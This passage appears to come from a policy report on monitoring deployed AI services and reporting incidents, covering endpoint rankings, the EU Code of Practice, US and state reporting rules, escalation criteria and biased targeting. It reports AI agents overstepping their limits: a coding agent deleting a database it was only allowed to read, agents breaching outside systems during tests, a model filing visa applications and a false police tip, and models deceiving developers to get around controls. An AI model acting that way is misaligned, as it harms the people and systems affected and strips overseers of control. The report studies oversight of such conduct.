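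The results have been disappointing. The European Commission's *National and European Medicines Agency experience regarding the list of medicines* (2019) describes a comparison of side-effect reports for 11 drugs in the year before and the year after they joined the list. Reporting grew significantly faster for two of the five drugs with new active substances. Growth did not speed up for any of the six drugs listed because of a safety study, and it slowed for three of them. The sample was too small to settle whether the scheme works, but it gives little reason to expect a warning label on E to bring in many reports. Only 30% of the patients in a 2017 survey had seen the triangle. An AI monitor should therefore collect its own sample from a new endpoint rather than wait for users to report problems.

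The list also grew from 105 medicines in April 2013 to 2,099 in December 2016. Required safety studies were the reason for 88% of the entries, many of which were established drugs. The provisional tier could grow in the same way if every small update put an endpoint back into it, so an endpoint should re-enter only after a change that could plausibly affect the harm rate.

Another problem was that the list names products rather than active substances. Two drugs with the same substance could have different labels, and some patients thought the one without a triangle was safer. The committee that oversees drug safety suggested listing substances instead. For AI, the model corresponds roughly to the substance and the endpoint to the product. A new model on an old app and an old model on a new app for children each deserve their own minimum sample.

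### Hazards that go straight to the top

Expected harm is a poor guide to catastrophes. Suppose A could help someone make a biological weapon, and the analyst gives that outcome a weight of 10 million. If it happened between once in a trillion and once in a billion uses, it would add between 5,000 and 5 million to A's expected harm. That range would place A anywhere from level with D to far above every other endpoint. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a billion would take reviewing 3 billion uses without finding a case, which is six months of A's entire traffic.

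Kaur draws a similar conclusion about testing. A developer might be able to run at most 100,000 tests to help decide between two possible harm rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, finding no harm in any of them would less than double the odds in favour of the lower rate. In such cases, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger collections of test prompts and look for other kinds of evidence.

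An automatic rule needs no estimate. An endpoint would receive top-tier monitoring for a hazard if its model or tools made that hazard possible, whatever its rank. The hazards covered might include sexual images of children, help with biological and chemical weapons, and agents that control power grids or hospital equipment. Capability tests and the inventory's record of tools would show which endpoints qualify.

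The extra monitoring should cover only the relevant uses. For example, endpoint A could stay in the standard tier for small financial losses while specialists read every flagged conversation about dangerous pathogens. The list of hazards should also be short. If it included every harm that somebody considers serious, most endpoints would qualify for the top tier, which would then be too large to focus attention.

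### Monitoring a capability shared by several applications

Some faults are easier to find if analysts combine evidence from several endpoints. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals organise monitoring around what a model does, such as summarising or translating, instead of monitoring each application separately. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write notes during appointments and prepare discharge instructions. Each application occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. When analysts combine the evidence from all three, they discover that the omissions occur when the input is too long, and fix all three applications with one change.

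Combining the applications' counts makes an unusual increase easier to detect. Suppose, hypothetically, that three applications each normally have two omissions a month, and one month each has five. Chance alone would give a single application five or more in about 5% of months, so the analyst might reasonably ignore any one of them. Together, the three normally have six omissions a month and now have 15. Chance would produce a total at least that high only about once in 700 months.

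The calculation assumes that the three applications share a cause. If only the discharge instructions had a fault, the other two applications would dilute the evidence, so an analyst should look at both the combined and the separate figures. Kellogg and colleagues also expect that very high-risk applications will still need their own monitoring, and they recommend automated screening followed by human review of flagged cases. Their paper is a proposal with an imagined example, so it doesn't show how often shared faults occur in practice.

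The method works best for an organisation that can see several applications, such as a hospital group or the company that hosts the model. If A and D in the invented ranking ran on the same model, a tendency to ignore instructions might appear in A's 500 million conversations before it caused D to delete a database. The inventory already records each endpoint's model, so comparing endpoints that share one would take an analyst little extra work.

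### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way for developers of systemic-risk models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Following it is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers that sign the code to gather information after release about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They use this information to judge whether the model's risks might have become unacceptable and whether they need to update their report to the AI Office.

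If a developer runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model inside those products too. It must also take account of eleven example methods, though it doesn't have to use all of them. These include:

- collecting feedback from users and offering anonymous reporting channels
- paying people who find faults
- watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for patterns of use
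- analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy
- recording breaches of the rules on use and any incidents that follow

For outside testing, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are at least as safe as another model for the risk in question are exempt. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

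Measure 3.5 sets no minimum number of reviews and doesn't require a developer to rank its endpoints. Another part of the code requires risk tiers, but developers define them mainly by a model's capabilities, so the tiers would not distinguish a teenage companion app from a coding agent on the same model. A developer could use this section's ranking method to decide where its "appropriate" monitoring should be most intensive. The measure would apply to B if the developer of a systemic-risk model ran B itself. A company that ran B on a model it had only bought access to would have no duties under the measure.

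## Turning monitoring signals into incident reports

Closer monitoring produces more filter flags, complaints and odd test results. The monitoring team must work out which of these come from the same problem, how serious it is and who needs to know. Several laws set deadlines for reporting the worst cases, but their definitions of a reportable incident leave out much of the harm a team is likely to find.

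### From a flag to a report

Suppose the filter at Endpoint D, the coding agent in the invented ranking, flags a task in which the agent deleted a customer's database that its instructions only allowed it to read. A reviewer confirms the deletion and saves the prompts, the agent's log and the exact model version before anyone can overwrite them.

The reviewer then looks for similar events. Since an update ten days earlier, the agent has tried to delete data without permission in six other tasks, and backups prevented any loss. The seven events probably share a cause, so the team opens a single case. The team then judges the case's severity, which depends partly on the customer, since a hospital's patient records matter more than a shop's old invoices. If the case is serious enough, the team escalates it to people who can switch the feature off and who know the law. They notify the customer,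 the company that developed the model and, if a rule requires it, a regulator.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary US guidance for companies that train and test AI agents, follows a similar order. It recommends writing severity criteria in advance, running drills and giving outsiders a way to report problems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a case that shows the value of preparation. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the government, and then it emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

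Legal deadlines usually start when the developer discovers an incident, so they don't make detection faster. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline might have gotten the report to the police about a week sooner, while better monitoring could have gotten it there about two months sooner.

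### What developers must report, and how fast

This table compares the main rules for developers of advanced models:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
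| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same events, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from stolen model parameters, from loss of control of a model or from a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
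| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A state agency |
| White House statement of October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | Immediately | The federal government |
| Federal key practices (voluntary) | Incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's controls, and near misses | No legal deadline | NIST, NSA and CISA |

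Under the Code of Practice, a developer must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Illinois's SB 315 will have the same deadline and start date as the RAISE Act. According to Fischer and Presta, none of the recent cases of agents breaking out of their tests has clearly met the definition that the three states share.

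The federal process began on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic told the government that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design the reporting process, as Hoefer recounts.

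The three agencies published their guidance the next day. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaks its operator's rules or controls, even if the effects stay inside the company. Actions that an attacker directs don't count. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, because the first is defined by its source, the agent, and the second by its target, a computer system or information. The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident but not of a cybersecurity incident, because the model hacked nothing.

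The same event can count as an incident under one of these rules but not another. The lost database at D would be a control incident under the federal guidance. It could count as serious harm to property in the EU if the loss were large enough, but it would be well below California's threshold. If a teenager needed hospital treatment after the companion app at B encouraged self-harm, the EU definition would probably cover it, but California's wouldn't, because the case involves one person and nobody lost control of the model. It wouldn't be a control incident either, because the app took no action outside its task. American rules for advanced models would therefore produce fewer reports about B than about D, even though B causes more expected harm in the invented ranking.

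It is also unsettled who should do what when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas that need more work.

### Testing escalation criteria on real incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether escalation rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI law and from fields such as public health and finance, reduced them to eight criteria, and applied these to ten incidents. The aim was to decide whether an incident needed international coordination ("escalate"), a warning or support ("alert") or neither ("discard"). An assessor works through the criteria in order:

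1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military uses, apply?
3. Is it one of a few events that always require escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
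8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised fake images in bulk | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites seeded AI training data with Russian propaganda | Escalate |
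| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed AI involvement | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly told no authorities about flagged conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

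The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage. They worked less well for the fake images and the psychological harm, which qualified only after the assessors grouped many small events. Even then, neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining scores. The researchers must therefore have relied partly on their overall judgement when they decided to escalate, and another team could have decided differently.

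The school shooting case shows why an operator shouldn't simply copy these criteria. The researchers discarded it because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. That fits the first criterion, but the company would still need to investigate because the alleged failure was in its own escalation process.

Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often escalation rules fail, and the researchers had no independent verdicts to compare with their own. Their explanation of why incidents go undetected is more useful. They found four causes in current frameworks, including the EU AI Act and SB 53, and traced them to missing prerequisites. A trigger can't work until people agree on what counts as harm and someone collects the data.

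### Waiting for confirmed harm

Most triggers in both laws require harm to have happened. But a developer that sees its model help someone with a biological weapon may never learn what that person did next. If the developer waits for proof of harm, it may miss the only chance to prevent that harm. Gomez and colleagues argue for earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the warning sign and the harm.

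The precedent for the proposed list of "always notify" AI events is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which countries must report even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. The AI list has three entries: theft of a model's parameters, loss of the developer's control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the existing triggers in the two laws, the researchers found that only SB 53's clause on deceptive models applies without confirmed harm.

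Such a list is sensible for rare and extreme hazards, but it would be harder to apply than the health rules, because help with a weapon is a matter of degree, while a laboratory test can confirm smallpox. A model that explains to a nursing student how ricin affects the body shouldn't cause an international alert. The federal definition of a control incident, which came out after the stress test, also doesn't require harm. But it wouldn't cover help with weapons, because a model that helps a malicious user is following instructions.

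### Judging each event alone

One fake image may be a moderate harm, but thousands an hour are a severe harm, which an assessor will miss by scoring each image separately. SB 53 is written in terms of "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related ones. The AI Act refers to harm that can spread at scale but gives no method for detecting a pattern.

The remedy is to group incidents by cause and assess the severity of the group. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to do this for related IT incidents with the same root cause. For AI incidents, Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of shared cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window.

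Whether a group of incidents leads to a report depends on how broadly the team defines a cause. If "the chatbot gave bad advice" counts as one, nearly every complaint will fall into one enormous group that is always severe. If the team starts a new group for each version of the model, a fault that survives three updates will look like several small ones. The team should write down its grouping rule before it sees the month's incidents, or it could choose the rule that avoids a report.

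Grouping across companies also requires them to share data. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers national security and public safety, so it probably wouldn't help them notice that several companion apps were making users more dependent. Some patterns don't appear in any developer's data. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect data sharing between developers would not have revealed it.

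### Thresholds that developers cannot test

Under the AI Act, an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident. To use this as a trigger, a developer would have to list all relevant legal obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. "Serious harm" to health is also hard to apply, because developers have no agreed way to measure seriousness.

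California's definition of a catastrophe is precise but narrow. It requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion, so it leaves out a breach that causes 10,000 people documented psychological harm.

DORA falls between the two. Its thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000. A firm can check all of these from its own records. The percentage is particularly useful for monitoring small services, since a companion app with 50,000 users could never reach the 100,000 threshold but could easily harm more than 10% of its users. But an AI service can do harm while running normally, so someone would have to sample conversations to learn how many people it had affected.

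Gomez and colleagues also recommend raising the severity score when the victims are vulnerable. Some developers already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental-health risk, but they don't use these predictions to score incidents.

### Harms with no beginning or end

A standing condition is a continuing harm spread over many people, with no single event that marks its start or end. Teenagers' growing dependence on chatbots is an example. If a regulator treated dependence as an incident, it would always meet the criteria for cross-border harm and trigger constant alerts. If the regulator didn't, a harm that affects hundreds of thousands of people might never be reported.

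Some fraud happens every day, so banks compare their losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a preset tolerance. The Bank of England requires financial firms to set "impact tolerances", the points at which disruption to important services becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose applying this principle to AI, so that an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm would trigger a report.

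At Endpoint B, the companion app, for example, the filter flags about 23,600 of 20 million conversations in an ordinary month. Reviewers read 2,500 of the flags and estimate that 3,600 conversations are harmful, or 18 per 100,000. Suppose this rate usually stays between 16 and 20, and the operator sets a tolerance of 22.

| Month | Conversations | Harmful conversations found | Rate per 100,000 | Tolerance of 22 |
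|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 20 million | 3,600 | 18 | Not breached |
| Busy month | 30 million | 5,400 | 18 | Not breached |
| Quiet month after a model update | 14 million | 3,500 | 25 | Breached |

In the quiet month the app harmed slightly fewer people than usual, so an operator counting only incidents would have seen no cause for concern. But the rate had risen by 39%. With 2,500 reviews, the estimate of 25 is accurate to within about 2, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The operator should escalate the change and examine the update, even if no single conversation would qualify as a serious incident.

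The busy month stayed within the tolerance, although 50% more people were harmed. The operator therefore needs a second tolerance for the total number of people harmed, such as 5,000 a month. It also needs a fixed baseline, because if it compared each month only with the previous one, it could miss a 5% monthly rise that would leave the rate 80% higher after a year.

A tolerance can also make a bad situation look acceptable. A rate of 18 per 100,000 is not safe just because it is normal for B. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will in effect set their own baselines unless someone first standardises harm categories, as bank supervisors did under the Basel II rules. OpenAI publishes estimates of users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic has studied "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million Claude conversations, and found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000,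 though they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can combine the two companies' figures, and both come from one-off studies, whereas a tolerance requires regular measurements.

### Finding unequal harm in individual complaints

Operators have most of the data they need to set tolerances. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can work with individual complaints about a system and basic facts about the people who use it or whom it assesses. It looks for groups that appear among the complaints more often than their share of the population would predict.

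Suppose applicants over 50 make up 20% of the people a hiring tool assesses but 35% of those who complain about it. They are overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. Some of the difference might arise because older applicants are readier to complain, so the analyst has to assume a limit on that. Then:

relative risk ≥ overrepresentation ÷ reporting factor

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The reporting factor is the highest that the group's ratio of complaints to harm could be, divided by the average ratio. If older applicants complain at 1.75 times the average rate and the reporting factor is 1.25, their relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so they experience harm at least 40% more often than average. If the reporting factor is 2, the lower bound falls to 0.875, and the complaints don't establish any extra risk.

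Complaints arrive one at a time, and an analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. One of Dai and colleagues' versions limits this risk by treating the test as a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 for each group and bets that the next complaint will come from that group. If the group isn't overrepresented beyond the chosen factor, the stake shouldn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 and triggers a false alarm is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

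The researchers tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for groups that appeared at least twice as often as expected. The betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. A simpler test identified them after 34 reports, on 22 February, but its limit on false alarms is only approximate. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

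This is encouraging evidence that a few dozen reports can be enough, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had government data on who had been vaccinated, although they had to estimate the number of people in each combination of age and sex. Few AI operators publish comparable data about their users. The method can't detect harm that affects every group equally, because no group would be overrepresented. It also depends on people realizing that they've been harmed.

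### The Hugging Face breach and the limits of monitoring endpoints

The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, not serving customers, so even perfect monitoring of every public app and API would have missed the start of the incident. An inventory of deployed services doesn't include a developer's test environment. The developer's own logs and reports from the victims are the main ways to detect such a breach.

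California officials said the breach didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which asked for more information, but the AI Act probably didn't require a report. Fischer and Presta explain that the breach caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or other harm that clearly fits the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also lists such breaches, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

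Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission's AI Office could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

GovAI recommends that lawmakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
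- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways of attributing actions to particular agents
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test "safe harbour" arrangements that reward early and candid reports
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The second recommendation addresses the gap most directly, but it wouldn't be enough in California. A law that covered testing but still required death or injury would have excluded the Hugging Face breach. Lawmakers would also need to lower the harm threshold or accept reports of near misses.

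The safe harbour responds to the risk, which Hoefer also points out, that a prosecutor or plaintiff could use a candid report as evidence against the company. In November the White House task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website. A month earlier the task force had warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Limiting regulatory liability would remove one reason not to report, but it wouldn't by itself protect a company from lawsuits by the people or businesses it had harmed.

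## Checking the ranking and correcting it

A monitoring team finds the most incidents where it looks hardest, so next month's data tend to support last month's ranking even if that ranking was wrong. To find mistakes in the ranking, the team needs some evidence that doesn't depend on its earlier choices.

### How a ranking confirms itself

Suppose endpoints F and G are equally busy, and one conversation in 100 is harmful at each. The team happens to have ranked F higher, so it reads nine times as many conversations from F as from G.

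| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful conversations found | 90 | 10 |
| Share of all finds | 90% | 10% |
| Finds per review | 1% | 1% |

If the team assigns next month's reviews in proportion to this month's finds, F will get 90% of the reviews again, and the mistake can continue for years. The team can detect the mistake by dividing finds by reviews. The results, in the last row, give no reason to watch F more closely than G.

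Software that sends police to districts where earlier patrols discovered crime has the same problem, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, if two districts have equal crime rates, how patrols are divided between them in the long run depends on chance and on how many crimes the police had recorded at the start. If patrols discover crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second.

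A small difference between endpoints can grow in the same way. If the harm rates are 10% and 11% and the team always allocates reviews in proportion to the previous month's finds, the ratio of the second endpoint's reviews to the first's grows by 10% every month. After two years the second endpoint would get 91% of the reviews, although it causes only 52% of the harm.

The team can correct the ranking by giving each find less weight the more often it looks in that place. Ensign and colleagues did this by discarding finds at random. The team would discard 90% of the finds at F, which gets 90% of the reviews, and 10% of the finds at G, leaving nine from each. In simulations based on drug use in Oakland, one district should have received 57% of the patrols. The uncorrected model assigned it all of them, while the corrected model settled near 57%. Crime reports from residents reduced the error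 but did not remove it, even though the researchers assumed that residents reported crime accurately. User complaints alone are therefore unlikely to correct a biased ranking.

Dividing by reviews works only if reviewers apply the same standard everywhere. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined a model that Chicago's data scientists had built to decide which restaurants to inspect first. In a two-month test, the model would have found critical violations an average of seven days sooner than the real schedule did. But one of its inputs was the group of inspectors assigned to the restaurant, and the groups reported violations in 2.5% to 41% of their inspections. The researchers looked at restaurants that several groups had visited and confirmed that the inspectors caused this difference.

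The model had partly learned which inspectors were strict, so it moved their districts to the front of the queue. In two parts of the city, violations took at least 10 days longer to find than average. Sorting each inspector's list by risk, instead of one list for the whole city, worked better than retraining the model. An AI monitoring team can check for the same problem by giving all its reviewers the same few hundred conversations and comparing how many each reviewer calls harmful.

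### Keeping some reviews random

The team can't calculate a rate for an endpoint that gets no reviews. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, they can't find what the filter misses. The example tiers have this weakness because all the reviews at the general chatbot (A) and the image editor (C) come from flags. The team could instead use 300 of A's 3,000 reviews on randomly chosen conversations. Reviewers would almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but they would have a 95% chance of finding a new harm that occurs once in 100.

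The IRS, the American tax agency, audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line, alongside its targeted audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used data from these random audits to test whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered plenty of money but gave a badly biased estimate of total unpaid tax. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias. Giving every return a known chance of selection and weighting the results accordingly guaranteed an unbiased estimate, but made it less precise.

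Random audits can also show that an agency is pursuing the wrong goal. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not know taxpayers' race. The researchers then used a set of nearly 72,000 randomly audited returns, described in SIEPR's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*. When they selected returns from this set by the amount of tax people had failed to report, the gap reversed, according to Brown, a correspondent for NNPA Newswire. The extra audits of Black taxpayers therefore did not reflect larger amounts of unpaid tax.

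*Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) suggests that one reason for the IRS's choices is that the agency favours cases where wrongdoing is easy to prove. Teams monitoring AI services could make the same mistake. A coding agent that deletes a database leaves a clear log, but a teenager's growing dependence on a companion app does not, so a team that judges itself by confirmed cases will gradually shift its attention to coding agents.

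Critics of random tax audits object that the audits burden honest people and ignore what the agency already knows about cheating. Random checks of AI services would also intrude on privacy, because reviewers would read conversations that nobody had reason to suspect. Removing names and keeping the sample small would reduce this intrusion but not eliminate it.

### Testing news reports against official records

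A ranking that relies on news reports needs checking against a fuller record. For self-driving cars, California's mandatory collision reports provide one. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. They sorted the months in each record into six phases of incident emergence:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident |
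| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but they are fewer and milder |
| Rare and mitigated | Safeguards keep incidents few and mild |

The phases are meant to guide priorities. Harms in the first two phases might need only passive monitoring, while harms that are expanding rapidly, or are endemic and unmitigated, need immediate investigation.

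The two records agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. The correlation between the monthly counts was also weak, at 0.123, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not make it statistically significant. Of the five dates when the pattern of official reports shifted, only two appeared in the news data. The news-based record put 54% of the months under "no evidenced occurrence", although companies reported at least one collision in every month. (The paper counts 85 months, but its dates span only 74. Correcting this could change the figures slightly but is unlikely to produce good agreement.)

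The researchers then read the news-based entries, using what they knew about the industry. They excluded Tesla's cars, which had human supervision, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. They count the last two as matches for shifts that the statistics had missed. These matches are approximate, because the nearest shifts in the official data were in December 2021 and August 2023.

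This is modest evidence that expert reading helps. The researchers did the reading themselves, and they had the official data. The turning points also mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. Still, anyone who ranks endpoints from news reports should have someone who knows the market read the entries, because software that only counted them did little better than chance.

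There is no official record of deepfakes to compare with. Abraham and colleagues found that the signal from 296 incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. Their general rules would have classified this as "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had broadly reduced the harm. The label determines whether the harm calls for urgent investigation, so a team that uses phases should publish its reasons for each one it assigns.

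### Comparing four ways to choose among reports

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a regulator that could handle only half of the work it received in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. On average, 25 reports a month came from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. The researchers ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months. The priority policy chose reports of flaws that could do serious damage and that people could easily encounter or exploit. The diversity policy did the same but was also meant to cover many types of risk.

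| Policy | Average damage per report handled | Damage per unit of effort | Risks that got too little attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 21 | Technical and long-term risks, such as misaligned AI |
| Random choice | 205 | 25 | Much the same |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 50 | Problems that ordinary users report, such as poor content moderation |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 47 | Some of the same user-reported problems |

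The units are arbitrary. The third column divides average damage by average effort, which favors the diversity policy more than the researchers' own comparison does. The priority policy handled 22% more damage per report than the diversity policy, but its reports took more work, so its advantage per unit of effort was only about 6%. Covering more kinds of risk therefore only slightly reduced the damage handled per unit of effort, at least in the simulation.

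Parts of the result follow from the assumptions. The researchers set the damage scale for expert reports at five times the scale for users' reports. They also assumed that experts never report privacy problems, misinformation or bias. A policy that puts damage first was therefore bound to favour experts and the subjects they report on.

The researchers also modelled what happens when people stop reporting because nobody acts on their reports. Under policies that favour expert reports, users sent fewer reports over time, and problems with content moderation and user experience returned. The size of this effect is another assumption, but the mechanism is plausible and would be hard for a regulator to notice. A regulator that ignored complaints about a companion app would receive fewer of them and might conclude that the app had improved. It could guard against this by reserving some staff time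 for ordinary complaints and telling people what happened to theirs.

Cebrian and colleagues also applied two of the policies to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. The priority policy again dealt with the worst cases first. They measured damage with a software-generated toxicity score, so the result confirms that the sorting works but is little evidence of how much harm it would prevent.

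### Lessons from workplace inspections

The best evidence on what better targeting can achieve comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which with its state partners inspects fewer than 1% of American workplaces a year. Between 1999 and 2014, OSHA ran a programme that listed workplaces for inspection if they had had the highest injury rates two years earlier. Many local offices could not inspect every workplace on their lists, so software randomly selected which ones to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

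The researchers then estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved under other rules:

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the real programme |
|---|---|
| Highest average injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Highest injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

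*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade it covers.

The effect of an inspection may be smaller than 9%. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. In that analysis, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% (p = 0.07, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance), and each completed inspection prevented about 0.8 injuries. The comparison of targeting rules relies on later, more complicated methods, so the ratios in the table are uncertain too.

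One lesson that should carry over to AI is to average over several periods. Conversable Economist points out that injury rates vary from year to year, so a workplace can rank highest after one unlucky year. Moving to a four-year average achieved most of the gain, and officials can explain an average more easily than a machine-learning model. For an AI endpoint, the average should restart after a major model change, because the earlier data describes a different product.

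The other lesson is to consider how much harm monitoring can prevent, as well as how much harm is expected. In the invented ranking, the image editor (C) has an expected harm of 20,000 and the companion app (B) has 12,000. If C's operator already knows about its problem, closer monitoring might prevent only 5% of C's harm, or 1,000. If closer monitoring would prevent 20% of B's harm, or 2,400, B should get the extra reviewers.

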